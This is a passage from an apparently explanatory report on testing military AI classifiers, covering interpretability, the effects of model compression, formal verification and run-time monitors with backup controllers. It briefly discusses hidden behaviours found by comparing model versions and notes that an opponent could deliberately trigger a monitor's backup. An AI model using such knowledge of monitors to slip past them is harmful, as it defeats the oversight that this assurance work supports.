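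Showing that a model lacks a fault is much harder than showing that it has one. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". An assurance case usually needs to claim that a fault is absent, for example that the vehicle model does not use the ground. To support such a claim, an analysis would need to be complete, have a known error rate and remain valid when the model changes.

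An explanation is complete if it accounts for all of the behaviour. Testers can check this by scrambling everything outside the proposed mechanism. In the three-unit example, scrambling C changes nothing, so A and B explain the output completely. Current tools for large models fall well short of complete explanations. Natural language autoencoders' descriptions capture 60–80% of the variation in activations, so a mechanism could lie in the remaining 20–40%. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's version usually reduced a language model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing.

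Scrambling also has the same weakness as other tests, because testers can do it only on inputs they have. A unit that becomes active only in snow would look irrelevant if none of their images showed snow. To be sure that the unit is irrelevant, they would have to show from the network's parameters that no plausible image could make it affect the label.

Measuring the method's error rate requires cases where the right answer is known. Testers could train some networks to rely on the ground and others not to, then ask analysts to tell them apart. By the same formula as for error-free trials, if analysts found the fault in all 59 of 59 faulty networks, testers could be 95% confident that the method misses fewer than 5% of such faults. They would need a similar number of sound networks to measure the rate of false alarms. Researchers already test their tools on models with planted faults, but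 usually on only a few at a time. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

Networks with almost the same test score can behave very differently in new conditions, as Rainey and colleagues' radar networks did, so testers may learn little about a retrained model from an analysis of the earlier version. Light retraining may change a model's internal mechanisms less. Shone and Dunlap found that further training of a language model reused the functions of existing units, and that comparing units before and after this training helped to uncover hidden behaviours. Testers would still have to repeat the analysis for each version, which is practical only if software does most of it.

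### Whether that standard is attainable

The most optimistic recent argument is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata (2026) of the interpretability company Goodfire. It disputes the belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units, which was a main reason for building sparse autoencoders. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, almost no units were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units have one main role in each direction of their activity, about 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of another language model's units interpretable.

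If this is right, researchers can study a network's own units directly and avoid the errors that autoencoders introduce. AI agents could also run many of the experiments, making it easier to repeat an analysis for every version. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. In a network with a million units, 2–4% would leave 20,000 to 40,000 unexplained. Knowing when each unit becomes active also doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce a label.

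Sceptics can point out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had strong reasons to want a full explanation, have both turned to more limited goals. Years of work have produced useful detectors and investigative tools, but nothing that would let a tester rule out an unknown mechanism in a large model. The disagreement is about whether the unexplained part of a model will keep shrinking and whether it has to reach zero. An assurance case probably does not need a full explanation if its claim is narrow and other evidence supports it. For example, finding that the ground has little effect on the vehicle model's internal calculation could reasonably strengthen an argument that already rests on tests over many kinds of ground.

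None of these experiments used radar, sonar or thermal images. The closest are Cammarata's, on networks for ordinary photographs. Rainey and colleagues examined the internal features of radar classifiers to measure how far new images lay from the training data, but they did not change any activations to find what caused the classifiers' outputs. Military laboratories may have gone further without publishing the results.

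A radar classifier would be easier to analyse than a large language model in some respects, because it is much smaller and has only ten possible answers. Describing its units could be harder, since people recognise a cat's face at once but may not know what a pattern of radar echoes represents. Testers could start with two networks trained on the same vehicles, one on images where each type always appears on the same ground and the other on images where the grounds are mixed. If they could not tell the two networks apart by patching, they would have little reason to rely on it for a system in service.

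## What changes when a model is compressed for use in the field

Many models are too large or too slow for the computers on aircraft, vehicles and sensors. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) note in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* that a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far more than typical small devices can hold. Developers therefore compress the model, and the armed force deploys the compressed version.

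The vehicle model's assurance case relies on tests of the original model. Besides the accuracy score, the evidence may include the calibration of its confidence scores, the cut-off for its prediction sets, and experiments showing that it does not use the ground. Someone has to show that each still holds for the compressed copy.

### Three ways to make a model smaller

Quantisation stores a network's weights, the parameters that multiply its internal numbers, less precisely. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The software chooses a step size s for a group of weights and replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of s:

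weight in the copy = s × (w / s, rounded to a whole number)

With a step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 is 3.7 steps, which rounds to 4, so the compressed model uses 0.4. With 8 bits instead of 4, 256 values cover the same range in steps of 0.00625, and the weight becomes 0.36875. The rounding error is at most half a step, but one large weight can increase the step size for its whole group. At 4 bits, a group containing a weight of 3.5 would need steps of 0.5, and 0.37 would become 0.5. Developers therefore give each small group of weights, often 128, its own step size. Some methods also round the activations.

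Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. The oldest method removes the smallest weights. A popular newer method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activation it acts on, and removes those with the smallest products. Wanda would keep a weight of 0.1 acting on an activation of 2 (a product of 0.2) ahead of a weight of 0.5 acting on an activation of 0.1 (a product of 0.05). Scattered zeros don't reduce storage or running time unless the software and hardware can skip them. Rath and Maliakkal measured no reduction in either from pruning on Apple computers. Some graphics chips can run faster if two in every four consecutive weights are zero, but this stricter pattern usually damages the model more.

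Distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the scores of the original, the "teacher". For each image, the loss compares the teacher's score p for each type with the student's score q:

loss = sum over all types of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose the teacher gives 90% to the T-72 and 10% to the T-62. A student that gives the same scores has a loss of zero, and one that gives 99% and 1% has a loss of 0.14. The teacher's scores show that the image looks somewhat like a T-62, which the label "T-72" alone does not. The student may reach similar scores by a different calculation, unlike a quantised copy, whose weights all lie close to the original's.

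### How an average hides changed answers

Suppose the vehicle model's accuracy on 3,000 test images falls from 94.0% to 93.8% after compression. The loss looks trivial, but the individual answers could have changed like this:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 2,742 | 78 | 2,820 |
| Original wrong | 72 | 108 | 180 |
| Total | 2,814 | 186 | 3,000 |

The answer changed from right to wrong on 78 images and from wrong to right on 72, together 5% of the test images. If gains and losses were equally likely, chance could easily produce a split as uneven as 87 to 63, so a standard statistical test would not detect a difference in accuracy. But 78 of the compressed copy's 186 errors are new, and an analyst who had learned where the original fails would not expect them.

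The harm also depends on which classes the errors affect. Suppose the original model classified 291 of the 300 rocket launcher images correctly. If launchers account for 24 of the 78 images that only the original model got right, and three of the 72 that only the compressed model got right, accuracy on launchers falls from 97% to 90%, while overall accuracy barely changes.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called such changes "flips" and measured them in language models. Across six kinds of quantisation and seven sets of questions, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one 8-bit method, which left the activations unrounded, caused almost no flips. Harder tasks had more flips. One 4-bit method flipped 8–16% of answers on a demanding general-knowledge test and 3–6% on an easier test of physical common sense. These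 counts leave out wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers. Those changes could matter for the vehicle model too, for example if the original mistook a truck for another kind of truck and the copy mistakes it for a launcher.

Dutta and colleagues use the margin, the gap between the model's two highest scores, to explain why gains and losses nearly balance. Rounding shifts every score slightly, and an answer changes when the shift exceeds the margin. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so a larger share of them change. In a 70-billion-parameter model, one 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. Because right answers outnumber wrong ones, roughly equal numbers of each change.

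The vehicle example is an extreme case, because it requires the compressed model to correct 72 of the original's 180 errors. A real model with 94% accuracy has few errors to correct, so a similar number of new errors would probably lower its average accuracy more and give testers some warning.

Flips can matter even when accuracy holds. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough when the test closely matches the intended use, but they found that models with many flips also wrote noticeably worse answers in open-ended conversations, which the accuracy tests had not covered. Military tests seldom match operations closely, so a compressed copy that changes many answers in testing may differ more from the original in the field.

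### Measuring change without labels

Testers can count changed answers without knowing which are correct, by running the original and compressed models on the same images and comparing their labels. A supplier may instead report how far the scores moved. Almeida Felicio (2026) compared two measures of this movement in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models.

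One such measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original's scores and the copy's. If the original gives 93% to the T-72, 5% to the T-62 and 2% to the other types, and the copy gives 88%, 10% and 2%, the total variation for that image is 5 percentage points. The average total variation over a test was close to the share of answers that changed. The ratio of that share to that average was typically 1.05, and it was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

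Compression reports give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses the same formula as the distillation loss, more often than total variation. It is less reliable for comparing reports on different models and texts. When two compressed copies' shares of changed answers differed by at least 10%, the Kullback–Leibler divergence in 11% of cases ranked the copy with more changed answers as better, compared with 1% for total variation. A defence buyer choosing between two suppliers' compressed models should therefore ask for the changed answers themselves, on images the buyer chooses.

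### Which examples suffer

Early evidence that compression harms some examples more than others came from image classifiers. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruning repeatedly damaged performance on particular images, as Rath and Maliakkal recount. Hooker's group later showed that compression worsened the unequal treatment of groups with few examples in the data. Military datasets have similar gaps, since they may hold thousands of images of common trucks and only a few of an opponent's newest launcher.

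Compression can harm performance on common examples more than on rare ones. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The compressed models still did better on well-known subjects, but that was also where they had lost a larger share of the original models' correct answers. One model, after mild pruning that removed 5% of its layers, lost 19% of its correct answers on obscure subjects and 38–40% on the rest. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

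Low confidence is a more dependable sign than rarity that compression will change a model's answers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a finding that 4-bit quantisation does most damage where the original model already had low confidence. Rath and Maliakkal cite a larger comparison, of 50 quantised models, in which uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. Testers could therefore start with the images on which the vehicle model's margin is small. They would still have to report results for every vehicle type, because neither rarity nor low confidence fully predicts which types will lose accuracy.

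### The case that moderate compression is nearly harmless

In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored language models on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Quantising to 4 bits lowered the average score by less than two percentage points in models with 1.5 billion parameters or more. They also point out that the realistic alternative to a compressed model is often a small model trained from scratch. A 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 64%, while an uncompressed model from the same family, with a third as many parameters, scored 51%.

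Those averages can also hide changes in individual scores. In one 3-billion-parameter model, 4-bit quantisation reduced the robustness score from 66% to 59% and raised the fairness score from 43% to 57%, while the overall score stayed at 63%.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared the three kinds of compression on the same models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the compressed versions kept these shares of the original's scores:

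| Method | Knowledge kept | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantisation (AWQ) | 99.8% | 87.4% |
| 4-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| 8-bit quantisation, including activations | 97.2% | 87.6% |
| Pruning half the weights (Wanda) | 83.7% | 40.2% |
| Pruning half the weights (SparseGPT) | 85.5% | 47.5% |
| Distillation into a narrower network | 95.1% | 61.4% |
| Distillation into a network with fewer layers | 92.3% | 47.0% |

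Quantisation preserved almost all the knowledge, but even the best method lost an eighth of the reasoning score. Testing only factual recall would have made every method look safer than it was. The data that developers use to decide which weights to remove also matter. Using reasoning examples improved a pruned model's reasoning by up to 50%. Developers pruning a radar model would presumably want these data to include images of rare vehicles and difficult conditions.

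### The case that it does hidden damage

Wu and colleagues found that, at compression settings most reports describe as mild, between 22% and 35% of the original models' correct answers became wrong. The compressed models typically gave these new errors a confidence of 40–60%, even after the researchers recalibrated the scores. A rule that sent only very low-confidence answers to an analyst would therefore miss many of these errors. Under the most severe compression, the calibration error sometimes fell because accuracy and confidence both dropped to almost zero, so a lower calibration error does not by itself show that a compressed model is more reliable.

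Pruning can do damage that common measures barely detect. Rath and Maliakkal used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of the language model Mistral-7B. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3.5%. But on questions that did not contain enough information for an answer, where the correct choice was "unknown", its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%. Two other models hardly changed at that level of pruning, but with 70% of their weights removed, all three became much more biased and chose "unknown" far less often. In military use, a model that no longer reliably indicates when information is missing could be as serious a problem as a biased one.

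Pruning does more harm, possibly because it alters how a model works. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, located the internal signal that makes two language models refuse harmful requests. The signal stayed in the same place in all four quantised copies but moved in four of the five pruned ones. An analysis of the original model's mechanisms may therefore not apply to a pruned copy.

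### When the measurement causes the difference

Some reported effects of compression come partly from the test. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, write the problem as a sum:

measured change = true change + change in the test's own error

If the test makes the same errors on both models, it can understate a difference but cannot invent one. If compression changes how often the test errs, it can invent or even reverse a difference. Abbas and colleagues give a striking example, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model chose between a correct and an invented answer to each of 2,000 questions. These are the changes in its accuracy after 4-bit quantisation, under four ways of scoring the same task:

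| Way of scoring | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability of each answer's text | +9.8 points |
| Total log-probability of each answer's text | +0.8 points |
| Choice of letter A or B, in the published order | −13.6 points |
| Choice of letter, averaged over both orders | −7.3 points |

This is partly because the published order always put the correct answer first, and quantisation changed how strongly models favoured the first option. A classifier that outputs ten scores avoids this problem.

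Another of their findings applies more directly to the vehicle model. Computers often process inputs in batches, and one common 8-bit method gave different answers to the same input depending on what else was in its batch. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8–6.4% of answers, compared with at most 0.6% for the uncompressed models. In two of the six models tested, rearranging changed more answers than quantisation had. Abbas and colleagues traced the effect to the rounding of activations. A 4-bit method that rounded only the weights showed little of it. If the vehicle model's 8-bit copy behaved the same way, it could give different answers in a laboratory that processed 64 images at a time than on an aircraft that processed one at a time.

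### Why the studies disagree

The studies compress models to different degrees. Rounding a weight to 4 bits changes it slightly, whereas pruning removes it, so pruning can overcome larger margins. Model size also matters. Larger models had fewer flips in Dutta and colleagues' tests, and in Lin and colleagues' tests one 4-bit method lowered the score of a 0.5-billion-parameter model by more than four points. Compression can also affect models of similar size differently. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, pruning half the weights with Wanda cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics from 77% to 19%, but Qwen-2.5-7B's only from 87% to 76%.

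Much of the remaining difference between the results comes from the choice of measure. Lin and colleagues averaged scores over many tasks, which lets gains cancel losses, while Wu and colleagues counted the questions that a model answered correctly before compression but not after. Both results can therefore be true of the same compressed model. The count of losses is more informative for an assurance case, because the argument depends on the original model's behaviour carrying over to the compressed copy.

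It is unclear whether compression would harm a radar classifier more or less than it harms these language models. The classifier is much smaller, which suggests more harm, but it gives most of its answers with high confidence, which suggests less. None of these experiments used radar or drone images, so the language-model percentages cannot replace a test of the vehicle model.

### Swapping in a smaller model from the same family

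A supplier may offer a smaller model from the same family instead of compressing the larger one. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) proposes two conditions for "trust-equivalence", meaning that users can trust both models in the same way. The models should base their answers on the same parts of the input, and answers they give with the same confidence should be equally likely to be right.

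One study tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 92%. For each input, the study used LIME and SHAP to find the three words that mattered most to each model. It measured the overlap between two models as the number of words they shared divided by the number of different words in both lists. Two lists with one word in common contain five different words, so their overlap is 0.2. The average overlap was 0.17–0.21 with LIME and 0.26–0.57 with SHAP. Some of the difference between models may come from the instability of the explanation methods.

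Calibration also differed by model size, but no size was consistently better. On the first task, the calibration error was 11% for the largest model and 1.3% for the smallest. On the second, it was 0.5% for the largest and 1.4% for the smallest. When prompted to state their confidence in words, the two smaller models gave an average of about 99% on both tasks. Image classifiers also differed by size. The average overlap between sizes in the ten most important patches of an image never exceeded 0.21.

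Meta trained the three Llama-2 models separately, so the experiment shows the effect of swapping one size for another and provides little evidence about compression itself. A quantised copy starts from the original's weights, so it is more likely to behave like the original. The study's closest case to compression is DistilBERT, a distilled version of the language model BERT, and its overlap with BERT was 0.30–0.52. A defence buyer should therefore find out whether the "small version" on offer is a compressed copy or a different model, because a different model needs its own assurance case.

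### Prediction sets after pruning

Developers can restore conformal prediction's guarantee of 90% coverage after compression, however much damage the compression did, by computing a new confidence cut-off for the copy. But the sets may grow. If the copy is less confident in the correct vehicle types, the cut-off has to fall to include them, and more wrong types get in as well. If it falls from 4% to 2%, for example, "T-72 or T-62" might become "T-72, T-62 or truck", which is much less useful to an analyst.

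Shihab and colleagues designed calibration-preserving pruning to limit this growth. Removing a weight changes the nonconformity score of the correct label by roughly the weight times the gradient, which is how fast the score changes with that weight. A small weight with a steep gradient can therefore matter more than a large one with a shallow gradient. The method squares this product, averages it over labelled examples, and combines the result with the importance score from an ordinary pruning method:

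effect of removing a weight = average of (weight × gradient)²

They tested it on DBpedia-14, a collection of encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories, by removing half the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. All four pruned versions had coverage of about 90%:

| Pruning method | Accuracy | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 31.0% | 11.2 |
| Wanda, calibration-preserving | 29.5% | 9.0 |
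| SparseGPT | 34.7% | 10.1 |
| SparseGPT, calibration-preserving | 36.6% | 8.6 |

The sets became 15–20% smaller, but a list of nine categories out of 14 is still almost useless. Two further experiments included the unpruned model, which makes it possible to see how much of the loss the method recovers:

| Model | Unpruned | Ordinary pruning | Calibration-preserving pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 1.43 labels | 2.31 labels | 1.88 labels |
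| Llama-3-8B | 4.5 labels | 8.9 labels | 7.2 labels |

In both cases the method reversed about half or less of the growth in set size. RoBERTa is the better comparison for the vehicle model, because its accuracy was 96% before pruning and 93% after the ordinary method. Its sets grew by more than 60% with that three-point fall.

The benefit may not be specific to calibration, because a simpler method that also used gradients reduced Wanda's sets to 9.2 labels, compared with 9.0 for the basic calibration method, a difference that could be due to chance. A more elaborate version of the calibration method, which concentrates on labels close to the cut-off, produced sets of 7.8 labels with SparseGPT. The basic method took two to four times as long to prune the model, but it adds no computation when the model is used.

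The final calibration examples must not be used to choose which weights to remove. Shihab and colleagues recommend recomputing the cut-off after any change to the compressed model, even a change to its temperature setting.

### Proving that two models agree

Formal equivalence checking tries to prove that two models give the same answer, or nearly the same scores, for every input within stated limits.

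As a very small example, suppose the original model's logit for "T-72" minus its logit for "T-62" is 0.37a − 0.22b, where a and b are activations between 0 and 1. Rounding the coefficients to the nearest 0.1 changes this to 0.4a − 0.2b, which is larger by 0.03a + 0.02b, an amount between 0 and 0.05. The label can therefore change only where the original's logit for "T-62" was higher by 0.05 or less. This holds for every possible image, including those nobody has collected.

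Such proofs are much harder for real networks. In a ReLU network, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 50 units can have about a thousand trillion combinations of states. An exact check may have to consider many of them. Faster methods add up the worst possible error at each layer, but the resulting bound may be wider than most of the model's margins. Pruning makes this worse because it changes the weights more.

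Shihab and colleagues prove that, if compression changes every nonconformity score by less than some amount ε, the compressed copy's prediction sets contain only labels whose original scores were no more than 2ε above the original cut-off. A bound on how much compression changes a model could also justify a strong belief that the new version is no worse than the old one, which greatly reduces the number of new trials a Bayesian assessor needs. But even a perfectly equivalent copy would repeat all 180 of the original's errors.

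### What a retest should contain

Testers should run the exact file that the armed force will field, on the same type of computer, with the same software and the same number of images at a time. They should first measure how many answers change for reasons unrelated to compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes an approach that counts only the changes beyond those caused by restarting the system, rearranging batches or switching the software that runs the model. For the vehicle model, the retest would include:

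- Both models' ten scores for every test image, so that others can recalculate the results later.
- The number of answers that got worse, got better, or changed from one wrong label to another, for each vehicle type and each main condition.
- A separate count of new dangerous errors, such as trucks labelled as launchers.
- A new calibration check, with a new temperature and prediction-set cut-off from images that played no part in the compression, and the average size of the resulting sets.
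- New thresholds for any detector of unfamiliar inputs, because compression changes the features and logits that detectors use.
- A repeat of the experiments that swap the ground behind each vehicle.

Testers should set the limits before they see the results. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a model meets a limit of one new error per 100 launcher images, they would need to test it on 299 independent launcher images and find no new errors.

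Testers can also compare the original model with its compressed copy on unlabelled images. Where the two give the same answer, compression has not introduced an error, so people need to label only the images on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 5% of 20,000 images from an exercise, people need to label 1,000 images instead of 20,000. This shows how many errors compression added or removed in those conditions, but not how many errors the two models share.

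## Mathematical proofs and run-time monitors

Two engineering methods can limit what a system does on inputs that testers never tried, even if nobody understands the model. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's outputs meet a condition for every input in a stated range. Run-time assurance adds a simple monitor to an unverified network and switches control to a backup when the system nears a limit.

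### A proof for a two-unit network

A property consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. Suppose a very small classifier takes the brightness of two patches of a radar image, x and y. It has two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero:

a = ReLU(2x − y)

b = ReLU(x − y)

The logit for "T-72" minus the logit for "T-62" is a − b, so the classifier outputs "T-72" when a − b is positive. For an image with x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, a is 0.8, b is 0.2 and a − b is 0.6. The property to prove is that the output stays "T-72" if each brightness changes by up to 0.1.

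Trying a thousand combinations would not prove this, because others lie between them. Interval bound propagation passes whole ranges through the network instead, taking the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

| Quantity | Changes of up to 0.1 | Changes of up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| y | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| a | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| b | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
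| a − b | 0.1 to 1.1 | −0.4 to 1.4 |

For changes of up to 0.1, a − b is always positive, which proves the property. For changes of up to 0.2, the proof fails even though the property is still true. The figure of −0.4 comes from subtracting the largest b from the smallest a, but no image can have both, because the smallest a needs a dark x and a bright y, and the largest b needs the opposite.

Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If x is no greater than y, b is zero and a − b is at least 0.2. If x is greater than y, both units pass on their inputs, so a − b simplifies to x, which is at least 0.4. The answer is therefore "T-72" in both cases.

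Two units have at most four cases, but 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. In practice, good bounds settle most units without splitting. In their experiments, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

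Katz and colleagues tested their method on an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's decisions filled a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers had proposed replacing it with 45 small networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and outputs one of four turns or "clear of conflict".

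The researchers checked ten properties. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the program ran out of time on the other four. The program also found a fault in one network, which contradicted the original table for a particular input. A further property failed on 35 networks, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the property had been too strict.

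Verification has since become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs solved all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The time limit was about two minutes per problem. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main competition. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%.

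Verification can also handle larger networks than the 10,000-unit example cited in the Department of Defense guidebook. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But size is only one source of difficulty. The best program solved 38 of a set of 60 problems, many of them hard and all on much smaller networks.

Verifiers can be wrong too. In the main competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and another established program, NeuralSAT, gave 94 such answers. An assurance case that relies on a proof therefore needs evidence that the verifier works. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. According to the guidebook, most formal methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers. A proof for the original vehicle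 model would not automatically cover its quantised copy.

Even a correct proof about a network may not show that the whole system is safe. The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time, but in flight the system gives new advice every second as both aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to check whether any sequence of advice could lead to one. They found such sequences even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant responses and another aircraft that flew in a straight line. Their result applies to the early prototype, which verification researchers had by then used as a standard test for years.

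### Why "looks like a tank" is hard to specify

The inputs to ACAS Xu have physical meanings, so an engineer can write "near and approaching from the left" as a range of distances and angles. The vehicle model's inputs are thousands of brightness values, and a trained model is needed largely because nobody can write down which combinations of them show a T-72.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image that a person has labelled and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the model's output. This avoids having to define a tank, but the proof covers only images that are almost identical to the original. A radar image of a T-72 in woodland would differ from one of the same tank on grass by far more than small changes in brightness.

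A property about the ground might be more useful for the vehicle model. Testers could hold the vehicle's pixels fixed, let the brightness of the surrounding pixels vary within a range, and try to prove that the label stays the same. A proof would cover every background in that range, whereas pasting the vehicle onto 100 patches of ground tests only those 100. The range would have to be fairly narrow, because unrestricted background pixels could form a second tank. The proof would also not account for how real ground alters a vehicle's own echoes.

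Another approach is to describe realistic changes with a second network that generates images. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network, so the property only has to refer to the generator's inputs. In one competition benchmark, the generator slanted pictures of handwritten digits. Several programs solved all 72 problems. They proved that the classifier was right throughout the stated range in 64 and found errors in the other eight. Such a proof covers only images the generator can produce, so testers would still have to show that a radar image generator produced realistic images.

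Properties can also be based on physical movement, but the movements may be tiny. In another benchmark, programs try to prove that a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when a camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best programs proved this for 93 of 100 problems, but an aircraft moves much further between two radar images.

### What certified robustness promises

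Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change within a stated limit alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that developers had trained specifically to make such proofs easier. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255:

| Photographs and network | Limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
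|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object, standard network | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 10 kinds of object, wider network | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 kinds of object, standard network | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 200 kinds of object, standard network | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Certification protects against an opponent who can alter an image only slightly. Unlike testing, the proof covers every change within the limit for each certified image, including changes that no attack program has found.

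But it reduces ordinary accuracy. Training for a limit of 8 instead of 2 lowered the standard network's accuracy from 84% to 57%, far below the 90% that the vehicle model needs. Certified accuracy also depends on what the verifier can prove in the time available. The wider network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier left more of its cases undecided, so the wider network may be more robust.

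The certificate does not show that an answer is right. If the model calls a truck a rocket launcher, a verifier may be able to prove that the model will keep doing so under any pixel changes within the limit. Like any other test score, a certified accuracy of 66% may not hold on new images. A camouflage net would change many pixels by far more than two brightness levels, so the proof would not cover it.

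### A monitor and a backup

Run-time assurance doesn't require a proof about the network. In the guidebook's design, a machine learning model that performs well on average runs alongside a less capable but more dependable alternative. A decision module chooses between their outputs in real time.

Suppose a learned controller is flying an aircraft that must stay above 300 metres, and the aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second. The backup controller can reduce the descent rate by 10 metres per second every second, so levelling off would take five seconds and 125 metres of height. If the handover takes half a second, the aircraft loses another 25 metres, so the monitor must act before the aircraft drops below 450 metres. This calculation uses the aircraft's altitude, descent rate and performance, and it is the same whatever the network does.

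Military jets already use this principle to protect human pilots. Automatic ground-collision avoidance systems predict the aircraft's path over the terrain, and if they predict a crash, they roll the wings level and pull up.

The monitor and backup can often be ordinary software, which engineers can check against a written specification. The guidebook's chapter on formal methods lists suitable techniques, such as programs that search code for errors or explore a model of its possible states. The strongest check is a proof that a computer can verify, and AI can now write such proofs for ordinary software. These proofs could cover the vehicle model's image-handling code and the software that switches to a backup, but they would not show that the model can tell a truck from a launcher.

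Adding a monitor also gives testers more to check. The guidebook says they must verify that:

- The monitor reliably identifies when the model is not dependable.
- Switching to the backup and back again is timely and reliable.
- The backup performs the mission adequately in the situations that trigger it.
- The components do not behave harmfully in combination.
- A human backup has enough time and attention to take over.
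- The whole arrangement works within the available power and cooling.

The threshold at which a monitor switches to the backup also matters. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) note in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that existing designs tend to be too conservative and can, in principle, still allow safety violations. A monitor that intervenes too early could keep an aircraft from completing its mission, and an opponent who worked out what triggers the backup might trigger it on purpose.

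### Flight tests on the X-62A

The US Air Force tests autonomous flight on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter also known as VISTA. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights in September 2024 with a run-time assurance system called Guardrails. The pilot tried to break the system's limits, which covered altitude, g-forces and a boundary on the map.

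Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre immediately, usually a level turn away from the boundary. The aircraft is in a safe state if that manoeuvre would keep it within every limit. Instead of switching abruptly, the system blends the pilot's command with the backup's according to the remaining margin:

backup's share of control = e^(−β × margin)

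The constant β sets how early the backup starts to act. If β is 1, the backup has 5% of the control at a margin of 3, 61% at a margin of 0.5 and all of it at zero. The pilot therefore has almost full control far from the limits and gradually loses it as the margin shrinks.

The system completed all 14 tests and kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. In the g-force test, the aircraft exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. The mathematical guarantee covered a simplified model of the aircraft, without wind, in which such overshoots could not occur. The flights are useful evidence that the simplification was close enough under these conditions, but they are too few to establish a low failure rate. By the formula for error-free trials, even 14 independent successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 19%, with 95% confidence.

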